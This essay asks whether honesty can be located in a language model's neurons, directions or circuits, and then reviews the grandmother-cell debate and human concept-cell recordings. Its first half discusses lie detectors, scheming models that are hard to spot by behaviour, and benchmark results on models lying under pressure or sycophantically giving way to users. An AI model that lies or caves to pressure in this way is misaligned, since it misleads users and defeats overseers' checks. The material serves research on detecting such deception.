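# Whether honesty can be localized inside a neural network, in light of the grandmother cell debate

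## What honesty in a language model could mean, and how it is looked for

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time, and it sometimes produces falsehoods it could have avoided. For example, a model that answers a plain question correctly may answer it wrongly when it is told to lie or when a user insists on a different answer. Honesty in a language model is the match between the text the model produces and what it internally represents as true. Researchers have reported several kinds of internal signal that track this match: single artificial neurons, single directions in the network's internal space, and groups of components spread over many layers. It is still an open question whether honesty is located in any of these. Neuroscientists have argued since the 1960s about a similar question, whether one brain cell can represent one thing, such as a person's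 grandmother.

If honesty is located in a particular part of the network, engineers might monitor that part while the model runs, strengthen its activity, or repair it permanently by changing the model's weights, the numbers set during training. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists monitoring models and modifying their internal mechanisms among the goals of studying the computations inside neural networks. Watching outputs alone may not be enough. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) cites the common argument that a sufficiently capable scheming model would be extremely hard to tell from an honest one by its behaviour.

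How good a lie detector has to be depends on its use. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) distinguish a weak hope from a strong one. The weak hope is that lie detectors can serve as one auditing tool among many. The strong hope is that they can support claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with at least 95% confidence. A signal loosely correlated with lying can be enough for the weak hope, but the strong hope requires a signal tied to the model's own beliefs, which is only one of the things researchers have measured as honesty.

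### Four things called honesty

Definitions of honesty vary widely. Among those collected in *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024), some require accurate information, some require only that a model not state what it does not believe, and one also includes calibration and self-knowledge. Four meanings matter most for anyone looking inside a network.

One possible meaning of honesty is the truth of a statement, which depends on the sentence and the world, not on the model. Most datasets for this research label statements as true or false in this sense. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) illustrates the risk of using such labels with the sentence "The city of Bissau is in Congo". The sentence is false, but a model whose training data never mentioned Bissau may not represent it as either true or false.

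The model's own representation of a statement's truth is a different matter. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad allow it three values: true if the model's stored knowledge supports the statement strongly enough, false if that knowledge supports the negation, and neither if it supports neither one. Nobody can look this value up, so researchers infer it from behaviour or training:

- Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, ask about the same fact three times without pressure, add two indirect questions when the answer is yes or no, and record "no belief" if the replies conflict.
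- *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a "default belief" as what the ordinary assistant consistently says with no incentive to lie, checked over five sampled answers.
- Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, accept any of three grounds: clear evidence earlier in the conversation, the answer the model gives once the pressure is gone, or training that could have succeeded only if the model had absorbed the fact.

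All of these can go wrong when the prompt changes the belief itself. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to convince the model otherwise. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed the model's belief about what it was, in which case "I am Qwen" was not a lie.

A model lies when it asserts something it represents as false. The assertion is necessary because a model that reads a user's false claim may represent it as false without lying. *Representation Engineering* (2023) draws a matching distinction between a truthful model, which avoids asserting false statements, and an honest one, which asserts what it thinks is true. The wording of a reply does not settle whether it is a lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) examined 190 replies in which Llama-3.3-70B wrote exactly "I do not know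 the answer." In 78 of them, the model had shown elsewhere that it did know, and in the other 112 the denial was honest.

Some definitions of lying, including the one Ren and colleagues use, also require an intent to make someone believe the falsehood. Leaving intent out makes lies easier to label, but it is still hard to determine what a model believes. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model fine-tuned (trained further on a narrow task) to claim that the sky is green. The model may be lying, it may have come to believe the claim, or it may have learned a reflex with no internal representation of falsehood.

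Finally, honesty can mean a disposition to tell the truth across many situations, including ones that reward lying. The MASK benchmark measures this disposition. On its 1,500 examples, the share of lies among ten models of the time ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Ren and colleagues also found that models trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60), so accuracy and honesty are separate traits. Because a disposition is not a single event in one conversation, it may lie in the weights without showing up as any particular burst of activity.

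One question shows how these meanings come apart. Suppose a user asks, "What is the capital of Australia?"

| Case | The model represents as true | It answers | Truthful? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Canberra | Canberra | Yes | Yes |
| Mistaken | Sydney | Sydney | No | Yes |
| Lying on instruction | Canberra | Sydney | No | No |
| Giving way to the user | Canberra | Sydney, after the user insists on it | No | No |

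A detector of false statements should flag the last three rows, while a detector of dishonesty should flag only the last two. If it also flags the mistake, it is detecting something other than dishonesty, because the mistaken answer is a hallucination, a confident falsehood that the model does not represent as false. The definition used by Hollinsworth and colleagues also explicitly allows a lie to be true. For example, a model that wrongly represents Sydney as the capital may answer "Canberra" when told to lie.

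A model that agrees with a user may have held that view all along, so agreement alone doesn't show sycophantic lying, in which the model gives way to the user. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, therefore looked for changed answers. They asked a model science and mathematics questions, first on their own and then with a short biography in which the user claimed expertise and stated a preferred answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a sycophantic lie. For comparison, they paired each switch with a case in which the model kept its original answer to the same question from the same supposed expert.

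### The parts of a transformer

Almost all of this research concerns transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. In Llama-3.3-70B, each vector has 8,192 entries.

Each layer adds something to the vector and leaves the rest in place. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step for one layer, with some details omitted, as

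h(new) = h(old) + attention output + MLP output

so the stream at any depth is the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier components have written to it.

Attention heads move information between tokens. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains that for every token, a head computes a key, which indexes the kind of information there, and a value, which holds the information itself. The head also computes a query for the current token, compares it with the keys, and brings over a mixture of the values whose keys match best. In the Australian example, a head could carry information from the user's words "I'm sure it's Sydney" to the position where the model is about to answer.

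The other half of each layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on one token at a time and consists of many neurons. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the residual stream with a single number, its activation. It then multiplies its fixed output vector by that number and adds the result to the stream. *Weight Patching* (2026) treats both heads and neurons as components that add their own contributions to this shared space. If a neuron for lying exists, it adds a multiple of the same vector to the stream every time it fires.

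A unit is one element of the network, such as a neuron or one entry of the residual stream, and a direction is a fixed weighted sum of units. If three units have activations 2, 1 and −1, and a direction gives them weights 0.5, 0 and −1, the activity along that direction is (0.5 × 2) + (0 × 1) + (−1 × −1) = 2. A single unit is a direction with one weight of 1 and all the others 0, so a claim about one neuron is a very specific claim about a direction.

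Whether single units deserve special attention depends on the part of the network. Inside an MLP, the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, and Barez and colleagues explain that this gives individual neurons a meaning that arbitrary mixtures of them lack. The residual stream has no such step, so a meaningful direction there need not align with any single unit. Even in MLPs, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers have also found such neurons in biological brains.

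### Reading the network and intervening in it

The usual way to read a property from activations is a probe, a simple classifier that computes

score = w·h

where h is the vector of activations, w is a direction learned from labelled examples, and the dot means the weighted sum just described. One easy way to get w is to average the activations over lies, average them over honest answers, and subtract. Once w is fixed, the probe costs almost nothing to run. Its score is not a probability, however. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad observe that a middling score may mean that the model is uncertain, or only that the probe cannot tell.

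Researchers usually grade probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. A value well below 0.5 means that the probe's scores reflect a real pattern but in the wrong direction. Al Zami and colleagues report such a case for false denials of knowledge, where an existing probe on Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.12 and so ranked honest answers above lies nearly nine times in ten. AUROC also doesn't show which threshold to use for flagging lies. In the same study, a probe of the same kind that read the network's middle layer ranked these lies well but caught none of them at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary answers.

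A good probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it. Researchers test whether it does by changing the activations during a run. Steering replaces h with h + αv, where v is a direction and α sets the size and sign of the change. Ablation switches off a component by setting its activation to zero or to an average value, so that researchers can see what fails.

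Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. A researcher might ask for Australia's capital once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to lie, then copy one head's output from the lying run into the honest run. Let M measure how strongly the model prefers "Sydney" to "Canberra". The share of the lie that the copied activation carries over is

(M patched − M honest) / (M lying − M honest)

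A ratio near 1 means that transferring the activation also transferred the lie, while near 0 almost nothing transferred. Barez and colleagues warn that the ratio can exceed 1, fall below 0, or become unstable when the two original runs barely differ.

### Four tests of a claimed location

Four tests help to judge a claim that a model's honesty is located in a particular neuron, direction or circuit. They apply equally to claims about brain cells.

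A component is selective if it is active for one thing and inactive for others. Researchers can easily miss a lack of selectivity. In the false denials that Al Zami and colleagues studied, nearly every lie was some version of "I don't know". Checking whether a reply denied knowledge, without reading any activations, separated lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.916. A neuron that responded to those words would therefore have appeared to detect lies very well.

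A component is invariant if it stays active when the wording and the setting change. A component that responds to the lie about Canberra should also respond when the model lies in French or lies about a bank balance.

A component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it abolishes the behaviour. Barez and colleagues score necessity as 1 − (M ablated / M intact), where M now measures how well the model performs the behaviour, and recommend a comparison with randomly chosen components of the same size. A component can contribute to the behaviour and still score low, because networks often contain redundant pathways. A high score can also mislead, since an ablation that stops a model from answering "Canberra" may have damaged its knowledge of geography without affecting its honesty.

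A component is sufficient for a behaviour if activating it alone is enough to produce the behaviour. Patching tests this when researchers copy the component's activations from a run in which the model lies into an honest run and check whether the model then lies. Steering tests it when they shift a lying model's activations along one direction and check whether the model becomes honest.

Detection depends mainly on selectivity and invariance, since a detector can be useful even if it responds to a by-product of lying. Steering requires sufficiency. Necessity seems the natural requirement for editing, which permanently changes the weights, because changing a component that isn't needed for a behaviour should leave the behaviour in place.

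### Three views

Honesty may have no such location. Smith and colleagues use the analogy of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can learn to expect these moves, even though they may result from the program's general search, with no part of the program devoted to them. Three views of honesty imply that there is something to find, but differ on what form it takes.

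In the single-neuron view, a few identifiable neurons carry the signal, and each is meaningful on its own. Theorists call this a localist code. If this view is right, researchers could detect dishonesty by measuring those neurons' activity, and correct it by raising or lowering that activity or changing the neurons' weights.

On the direction view, honesty corresponds to one direction in the residual stream, or a few, and many units carry the signal together in a distributed code. A probe could then read the signal with one weighted sum, and steering could add or subtract the same vector.

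In the circuit view, many attention heads and neurons act in sequence across the layers to produce honest and dishonest answers, and different kinds of lie may use different sets of them. A probe or steering vector would then read or alter the process at one point, while a lasting repair would have to change the several components that produce dishonest answers.

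## What the grandmother cell debate was about

A grandmother cell is a hypothetical brain cell that stands for only one familiar person or thing, such as your grandmother. Scientists disagree about whether the brain contains such cells and about what would count as one.

### Where the term came from

The idea is slightly older than the name. In 1967 the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed that the brain contains "gnostic" neurons, single cells that respond to complex things such as faces, hands or places. *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) traces the proposal to earlier research on vision and brain damage. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found that cells at later stages of the visual system respond to more specific patterns than cells at earlier stages. Other researchers had found that monkeys with damage to part of the temporal lobe had trouble telling objects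 apart by sight, and Konorski knew of patients who could no longer recognise faces after a brain injury. He supposed that cells become more specific at each visual stage until some respond to whole objects, and that the cells for each kind of object are grouped together in one area.

The name came from a joke that Jerome Lettvin told his students at MIT around 1969. In it, a neurosurgeon has found some 18,000 cells that respond only to a mother, whether in a photograph, in a caricature or upside down. The surgeon removes all of them from Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of a Philip Roth novel. Afterwards Portnoy remembers the blintzes he ate every Thursday but can't say who cooked them. He still understands what a mother is but has no concept of his own mother. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells.

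Two details of the joke matter for the later debate. Lettvin imagined thousands of cells for one mother, so losing a single cell would have made little difference. The surgeon in the joke also removed the cells to see what would happen, whereas most of the real evidence comes from recording cells' activity.

In 1972 Horace Barlow, a British vision scientist, published a "neuron doctrine" for the psychology of perception. He rejected grandmother cells because he thought one cell could not represent all the aspects of something a person sees. He argued that a small number of cells could, and he called them "cardinal" cells. The name refers to William James, who in 1890 had imagined consciousness attached to a single "pontifical" cell; cardinals rank below the pope and are more numerous.

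Around the same time, Gross and his colleagues reported cells in monkeys that fired selectively to hands or faces. Many researchers took these cells as evidence for Konorski's idea. But Gross points out that even the most selective face cells usually fire to a variety of faces, though more weakly. A group of such cells might therefore represent each face by the pattern of firing across the group, with no cell reserved for any one face.

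### Localist and distributed codes

In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart defined the two kinds of code for networks of simple computing units, and their definitions became standard. A local, or localist, code uses one unit for each thing. A distributed code represents each thing as a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things.

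Suppose that a network has four units, each of them on (1) or off (0), and has to represent four people:

| Person | Localist code | Distributed code |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1000 | 1100 |
| Ben | 0100 | 0011 |
| Carla | 0010 | 1010 |
| David | 0001 | 0101 |

In the localist code, anyone who sees the first unit switch on knows that the network is representing Anna. In the distributed code, the first unit switches on for both Anna and Carla, so an observer has to look at other units too.

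A distributed code can represent more things than a localist code with the same number of units. Four units can represent only four people in a localist code, but six in a distributed code where each person is a different pair of active units. With 20 units, a localist code can represent 20 people, while a distributed code with ten units active at a time can represent 184,756. A distributed code can also give similar things similar patterns, so what a network learns about one carries over to the others.

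A sparse code is a distributed code in which only a small fraction of the units is active for any one thing. A researcher who records from a few cells can mistake it for a localist code, and much of the later argument is about how to tell the two codes apart.

### The case for dedicated cells

By the 2000s most neuroscientists and psychologists favoured distributed codes, and textbooks often mentioned grandmother cells only for contrast. In 2009 Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, argued that his colleagues had dismissed the idea too quickly. *An extension of the localist representation theory* (Roy, 2013) quotes Bowers's key claim that a unit "codes for one familiar thing" and does not directly contribute to representing anything else.

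Bowers distinguishes between what a neuron codes for and what it responds to. A cell that codes for your grandmother may also fire, more weakly, when you see a woman who looks like her. In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Bowers explains that recognition happens when the cell's firing passes a threshold. On this account, a face cell that responds a little to many faces may still code for only one of them.

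Mike Page, a psychologist at the University of Hertfordshire, had defended a similar position since 2000, when he published *Connectionist modelling in psychology*. In his view, a model is localist if it contains localist units, even if the rest of it uses distributed codes. *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices, and complementary-learning systems* (Page, 2017) defines a localist code for faces as one in which every familiar face has at least one unit that responds most strongly to that face. Each unit may have several copies, which would protect the memory of a face against the loss of a cell.

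Page used this definition to attack a well-known argument for distributed codes. In 1996 Abbott, Rolls and Tovee analysed recordings from 14 face-selective neurons in macaque monkeys. They estimated that N neurons could distinguish about

3 × 2^(0.4N)

faces with 50% accuracy. By this formula, 5 neurons can distinguish about 12 faces and 10 neurons about 48, so every five extra neurons multiply the number by four. If each neuron simply detected one face, they reasoned, the number of faces would grow only in proportion to the number of neurons. They concluded that the code was "truly distributed".

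Page replied that his great-aunt looked like his grandmother, so a cell that codes for his great-aunt should fire fairly strongly when he sees a picture of his grandmother, and much less when he sees one of Giant Haystacks, a very large wrestler. The cell's activity therefore helps to tell the grandmother from the wrestler, although it codes for neither. Recording from more such cells would distinguish more faces, as Abbott and colleagues found. Page then built a localist network, tested it on patterns derived from 110 photographs of faces, and reproduced the effect.

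This defeats the argument from exponential growth, but it doesn't show that monkeys have localist face cells. If both kinds of code predict the same recordings, the recordings are not evidence for either.

### What happens when two patterns are active at once

Bowers also suggested that a brain might need dedicated cells because distributed patterns can become ambiguous when they combine. People often hold several things in mind at once, such as the words in a short list.

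The four people in the table show the problem. If the network represents Anna and Ben at the same time by adding their distributed patterns, the result is

1100 + 0011 = 1111

If it represents Carla and David, the result is

1010 + 0101 = 1111

No part of the network that receives 1111 can recover which pair it represents. Researchers call this ambiguity of blended distributed patterns the superposition catastrophe. The localist code avoids it because every combination of people has its own total. For example, Anna and Ben give 1100, while Carla and David give 0011.

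Later AI researchers use the word "superposition" differently, to mean storing more features than there are units by giving the features overlapping directions. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes these directions as nearly orthogonal, or close to right angles to each other. The superposition catastrophe, by contrast, is a failure to recover several things that are active together.

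*Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (Bowers, Vankov and colleagues, 2014) tested whether learning would produce dedicated units by training a network to keep several words active at once. The network succeeded by learning highly selective units, many of them localist units for letters or words. *Parallel Distributed Processing Theory in the Age of Deep Networks* (Bowers, 2017) reports that networks that learned to recall one item at a time developed distributed codes, while similar networks that learned to recall sequences developed localist ones.

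A further experiment complicates this explanation. In *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015) made up 1,000 words by combining ten opening sounds, ten vowels and ten endings. They trained one version of their network on 30 of these words and another on 300. Both had 200 hidden units, the units between input and output, and both trained until they could recall lists of six familiar words half the time. The network trained on 30 words then failed almost completely on new words, while the one trained on 300 did very well. The researchers recorded from the hidden units and removed them one at a time, and found that the networks that succeeded with new words had learned localist codes.

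This result was surprising because many psychologists had assumed that a network needs a distributed code to handle new cases. The network with the small vocabulary could recall lists of familiar words, and so could an earlier network by Botvinick and Plaut that used a distributed code for letters, which suggests that holding several things at once does not always require localist units. Networks seem to have learned localist units because they had to both recall several items and handle new ones.

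A sparse code might also avoid the superposition catastrophe. If only a few units in a very large population are active for each thing, two patterns will rarely add up to the same total as another two. Bowers and colleagues found that sparseness was not what made their networks succeed, but a network with 200 hidden units can form far fewer sparse patterns than a brain can. Their results show that learning can produce localist units without a programmer putting them there, but not that the brain has learned the same solution.

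### Plaut and McClelland's reply

David Plaut and McClelland, who had helped to develop the distributed approach, answered Bowers in 2010 with *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, which argues that a code is localist or distributed only relative to a chosen set of things. Their example is a model of reading that McClelland and Rumelhart published in 1981, with three layers of units. The bottom layer detects the strokes of letters, the middle layer has a unit for each letter in each position, and the top layer has a unit for each word. When the model reads "time", the middle-layer units for T, I, M and E in their respective positions switch on. Each also switches on for other words with the same letter in the same position. The middle layer is therefore localist for letters and distributed for words.

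The same point applies to Bowers's own networks. A network can't have a dedicated unit for a word it wasn't trained on. Any localist units that help it recall new words must stand for something smaller, such as letters or sounds, so the code for the new words is distributed across those units.

Plaut and McClelland also distinguish a network's activity from its knowledge. Activity is the pattern of firing that an input produces. Knowledge lies in the strengths of the connections between units, which determine that pattern. The reading model combines distributed activity with localist knowledge. Seeing "time" activates many units, but the knowledge that these letters form a word lies only in the connections to one word unit. If a researcher deletes that unit, the model can no longer identify "time" as a word.

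They suggest that Bowers's phrase "codes for", which he never defined, refers to knowledge. This makes sense of his claim that a cell may respond to many things but code for only one. But it weakens his evidence, which is mainly recordings of selective cells, because recordings measure activity rather than knowledge. Removing cells, as the surgeon did in Lettvin's story, would be a better test of where knowledge lies. If there are many copies of each cell, a researcher would have to remove nearly all of them to see an effect.

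Recordings of selective cells are limited even as evidence about activity, because nobody can prove that a cell responds to only one thing without testing it on everything. In 1992 Young and Yamane reported a neuron in a monkey's temporal lobe, one of about 850 they had recorded, that responded strongly to one of 27 faces and weakly to another. Plaut and McClelland point out that the cell may have responded to some feature that was distinctive among those 27 faces but common elsewhere. A defender of localist codes could say that the other neurons coded for faces outside the set, but the selective neuron might have responded to some of those faces too.

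The reply also distinguishes two properties that are easy to confuse. Sparsity is the fraction of units that are active for a given thing. Perplexity, Plaut and McClelland's term, is the degree to which the things that activate a given unit are unrelated. For example, a unit that responds to five varieties of tulip has low perplexity, while one that responds to a tulip, a bridge and the word "time" has high perplexity.

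A sparse code can still have units that respond to many things. On average,

things per unit = number of things × fraction of units active for each

If a population of 1,000 units represents 500 things, and each thing activates 10 units, the fraction of units active for each thing is 0.01 and each unit responds to five things on average. Those five may be closely related or have nothing in common. In rodents, for instance, the same hippocampal cell can fire at completely different places in two very similar environments.

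Conversely, Bowers and colleagues note that units can be perfectly selective even when their activity is not sparse. If the 1,000 units represented only four people, with 250 units dedicated to each, a quarter of the units would be active at a time, but each would still respond to only one person.

Bowers had argued that parallel distributed processing (PDP), the school of modelling to which Plaut and McClelland belong, is committed to dense codes whose units respond to unrelated things, so selective neurons would count against it. Plaut and McClelland deny that commitment because, in their view, learning produces whichever code suits the task. They had already made this argument against Page in *Stipulating Versus Discovering Representations* (2000). Networks tend to learn dense, overlapping patterns when similar inputs need similar outputs, as in reading English aloud, and sparse patterns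 with little overlap when similar inputs need unrelated outputs, as in putting names to faces. Plaut and McClelland accepted that sparse codes can resemble localist ones.

This flexibility makes the PDP position more plausible but harder to test. If learning can produce any mixture of sparsity and perplexity, finding a highly selective cell does not refute it. Both camps agree that such cells exist and that learning can create them, but they disagree about whether the cells are dedicated to single things or lie at one end of a range of distributed codes.

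### Toast, tulips and "one thing"

The most important objection in the reply concerns what it means for a cell to code for "one thing". A grandmother seems an easy case because she is a particular person whom her grandchild meets many times. Plaut and McClelland ask about other particular things: Plaut's 2001 Volkswagen Jetta, one of the tulips in a vase on McClelland's dining table, and the piece of toast Bowers ate on the morning of February 28, 2009.

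Bowers saw that piece of toast only once, so he can't have had a cell for it beforehand. He recognised it as toast because of his experience with other toast. A theory of recognition has to explain such cases, since people constantly see cars, dogs and flowers they have never seen before.

If a defender of localist codes proposed a cell for toast in general, that cell would not distinguish between toasts with different bread, browning or toppings. Adding cells for buttered toast and toast with Marmite would not solve the problem, because however many cells the theorist adds, some difference without its own cell will matter on some occasion. Plaut and McClelland raised the same difficulty in 2000, when they asked whether a reader who meets the misspelling "Antartica" needs a new unit for it.

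The theorist could instead assign a cell to every piece of toast that a person has eaten. A new piece would then activate many of these cells, each according to how similar the new piece was to the earlier one, and together they would identify it as toast. But the knowledge of what toast looks like would then be spread over many cells, so the theorist would have given up the localist position. Plaut and McClelland think distributed codes handle the whole problem more naturally. Two pieces of toast produce overlapping patterns, where the overlap reflects what the pieces have in common and the rest reflects how they differ.

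Bowers replied that the theory is only about familiar things, so McClelland needs a cell for a particular tulip only if he can identify that tulip among others. Otherwise a cell for tulips in general is enough, and McClelland recognises a tulip when that cell fires beyond its threshold. The details that make each tulip look different might come from the particular set of cells active across all levels of the visual system.

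This answer is a good reply to the common criticism that the brain has too few cells for everything a person could see. It also affects which experiments are relevant. In 2017 Chang and Tsao reported that neurons in monkeys represented human faces with a distributed code, and took this as evidence against cells for individual faces. But the monkeys did not know the people in the pictures, and Bowers points out that no one had predicted dedicated cells for strangers. Bowers, Martin and Gale make the same complaint about the wider literature in *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*.

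The argument about toast was mainly about what counts as a separate category, although Bowers describes it as being about the number of cells. Familiarity doesn't settle that question. Someone who eats toast every day is familiar with toast, with toast and Marmite, and perhaps with the toast from a particular café. Bowers could accept separate cells for all of these, since he allows for cells at different levels of description. But he would then need a way to determine, before recording from any cells, which categories are familiar enough to have one. Otherwise, a researcher who failed to find a cell for café toast could always say that the person did not know it well enough.

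His answer also gives distributed codes a large role. If a pattern across many cells represents what is distinctive about each tulip, the dedicated cell explains only how a person identifies it as a tulip. This claim is narrower than the phrase "grandmother cell" suggests and easier to defend. It can also be tested, because damage to all the tulip cells should leave a person able to see a flower in detail but unable to tell that it is a tulip.

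Defenders of grandmother cells don't agree on what the "one thing" is either. In a comment on Bowers's post, Max Coltheart objected to calling a person's grandmother a "familiar category". He wrote that she is an individual, and that a cell that responds to a category, however narrow, is by definition not a grandmother cell. Roy's definition includes cells for whole categories such as animals, cars and houses.

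### Are concept cells grandmother cells?

The argument over definitions sharpened after researchers recorded concept cells, human neurons that respond to pictures of a particular person or thing, to its written and spoken name, and sometimes to related people or things. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, argues that these are not grandmother cells. She regards the grandmother cell as a failed idea that researchers mostly abandoned without disproving it. The idea grew out of a model of the visual system in which simple signals feed into increasingly specific cells. Concept cells, she argues, belong to a sparse code that the brain learns by association, which is why a cell that fires to Jennifer Aniston may also fire to her co-star Lisa Kudrow.

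Asim Roy, an information systems researcher at Arizona State University, rejected this in a commentary on Barwich's article. Roy (2020) argues that the two terms describe the same cells, because both kinds are selective, stand for something complex and meaningful, and respond to it in several forms, such as a face and a spoken name. He cites Gross, who wrote that the original grandmother cell was supposed to respond across the senses. A cell that links a face to a voice must have learned an association, so in Roy's view learning by association can't distinguish the two ideas.

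Roy is right that the original definition doesn't rule out learning by association. He is less convincing when he claims that a single cell can't be part of a distributed code if its activity has a meaning. The letter units in McClelland and Rumelhart's reading model are a counterexample. The unit for T in the first position has a clear meaning, and it is also one part of the pattern for "time".

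Whether the terms mean the same thing depends largely on how to treat the extra responses. If a grandmother cell must stand for one person and nothing else, a cell that codes for both Aniston and Kudrow is not one. Roy and Bowers could answer that the cell codes for Aniston and merely responds to Kudrow. Testing that answer would require knowing what the rest of the brain does with the cell's activity, which a recording of the cell alone doesn't show. Barwich objects more generally to saving the idea of a grandmother cell by adjusting its definition to fit each new finding.

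### The questions the debate leaves

A claim about what a cell codes for needs a stated set of things and a rule for when two examples count as the same thing. A cell that looks dedicated when researchers test it on 27 faces may turn out to be one of many shared cells when they test it on thousands.

Whether a network's code for something is localist or distributed depends on which units are examined. One layer can be localist for letters and distributed for words, while the layer above it is localist for words. Finding a distributed code in one brain area therefore doesn't rule out dedicated cells in another. Page considers this defence of localist coding logically valid but unsatisfying, because a theorist can always say that the right cells are somewhere else.

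Finally, the best code depends on what the brain uses it for. Patterns with little overlap allow fast learning, because a new memory does little damage to old ones. Overlapping patterns make it easier to apply old knowledge to new cases, while selective units help the brain represent several things at once without confusing them. A selective cell may also have no important use. It could fire every time a person sees their grandmother and still play no part in recognising her.

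## What recordings from human neurons show

Most of what neuroscientists know about concept cells comes from people with severe epilepsy. Researchers can't ethically implant electrodes in a healthy person's brain just for an experiment, but some of these patients need them for medical reasons and agree to take part in studies while they are in hospital.

### How researchers record single neurons

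Drugs fail to control seizures in about a quarter of people with epilepsy. Surgeons can help some of them by removing the tissue where the seizures start. If scans and scalp recordings don't show where that is, surgeons insert thin electrodes deep into the brain and wait a few days to a couple of weeks for seizures. Many of these electrodes end in the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and amygdala and that people need to form new memories.

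The electrodes are hollow, and researchers thread a bundle of wires through each one so that the tips stick out a few millimetres into the tissue (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014, *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*). The wires pick up electrical pulses, called spikes, from nearby neurons.

One wire often picks up spikes from several neurons, so researchers sort the spikes by shape. In a 16-minute recording, a single wire in one patient's hippocampus picked up 17,439 spikes. After sorting them, researchers found that a neuron that produced 4% of the spikes responded to a picture of Vladimir Putin, and another that produced 1% responded to the Taj Mahal. The Taj Mahal response had not been visible in the unsorted spikes. However, some of the "neurons" in these studies are really two or more cells that researchers couldn't separate.

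To find out what the neurons respond to, researchers run a screening session of about half an hour. They show the patient around 100 pictures, six times each, for one second at a time. They choose the pictures to suit the patient, and include relatives, celebrities, animals and landmarks. Later they run more tests with whatever triggered a response.

### The Jennifer Aniston neuron

Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues used this method in the 2005 study that made concept cells famous. Their best-known neuron responded to seven different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston, but not to 80 pictures of other people, animals and places. The Aniston pictures differed in pose, clothing and background, so the neuron was unlikely to be responding to a visual detail they shared. Some neurons also responded to a person's written name, and a later study found responses to names spoken by a synthetic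 voice.

These neurons' firing depends more on what the patient recognises than on what is on the screen. When researchers flashed a picture so briefly that patients recognised it only some of the time, the neurons fired only when the patient recognised it. Similar neurons fired when patients imagined a picture, or recalled a video clip while nothing was being shown.

On average, responsive neurons in these studies fire to between 1% and 3% of the pictures. Some fire to more than one thing. Besides the neuron for Aniston and Kudrow, Rey and colleagues list neurons that fire to both the Eiffel Tower and the Tower of Pisa, and others that fire to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda. Other neurons fired to only one person or thing in the session, but a session tests very few of the people and things a patient knows.

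### What a hundred pictures can reveal

Suppose that a neuron responds to a fraction a of all the things a person can recognise. The chance that it stays silent for one randomly chosen picture is 1 − a, so the chance that it responds to at least one of S pictures is

1 − (1 − a)^S

If a neuron responds to 0.5% of things, there is a 39% chance that at least one of 100 pictures will trigger it. If it responds to only one thing among 20,000, the chance is 0.5%. Researchers who recorded from strictly dedicated cells would therefore see almost no responses.

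*Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, 2006) analysed 34 sessions, with an average of 42 neurons and 88 pictures in each. If every neuron were dedicated to one of 20,000 things, about one session in five would contain a responsive neuron. The sessions actually contained an average of 7.9 responsive neurons each.

Having many copies of each dedicated cell would not remove the discrepancy, because a neuron's chance of responding depends only on whether the thing it is dedicated to is among the pictures. The brain might devote more cells to the people who matter most, and pictures of relatives and of the researchers do trigger more responses than pictures of celebrities, which trigger more than pictures of strangers. But for dedicated cells to explain the recordings, nearly a fifth of all the cells would have to be dedicated to what appears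 in the 88 pictures of a typical session.

Waydo and colleagues used this reasoning in reverse to estimate a from the responses of 1,425 neurons. They began by treating every value of a as equally likely and then used Bayes' rule to update on the data. If a neuron responds to k of S pictures, the probability of each value of a is proportional to

a^k × (1 − a)^(S − k)

One silent neuron is weak evidence, because a neuron that responds to 0.5% of things will often respond to none of the 100 pictures. Combining data from many neurons gives a much narrower range. Waydo and colleagues concluded that a neuron probably responds to between 0.2% and 1% of things, with a best estimate of 0.54% under their stricter definition of a response. An adult can recognise roughly 10,000 to 30,000 kinds of object, so each neuron would respond to 50 to 150 of them. Each thing would activate about five million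 of the billion or so neurons in the region.

They regarded this as an upper bound, because electrodes miss most of the neurons around them, which stay silent, and because familiar pictures trigger more responses than unfamiliar ones. They also considered that the neurons might belong to a memory system that tracks only a few hundred things at a time, in which case 0.54% would be one thing or a few. As Plaut and McClelland argued, the answer depends on the chosen set of things.

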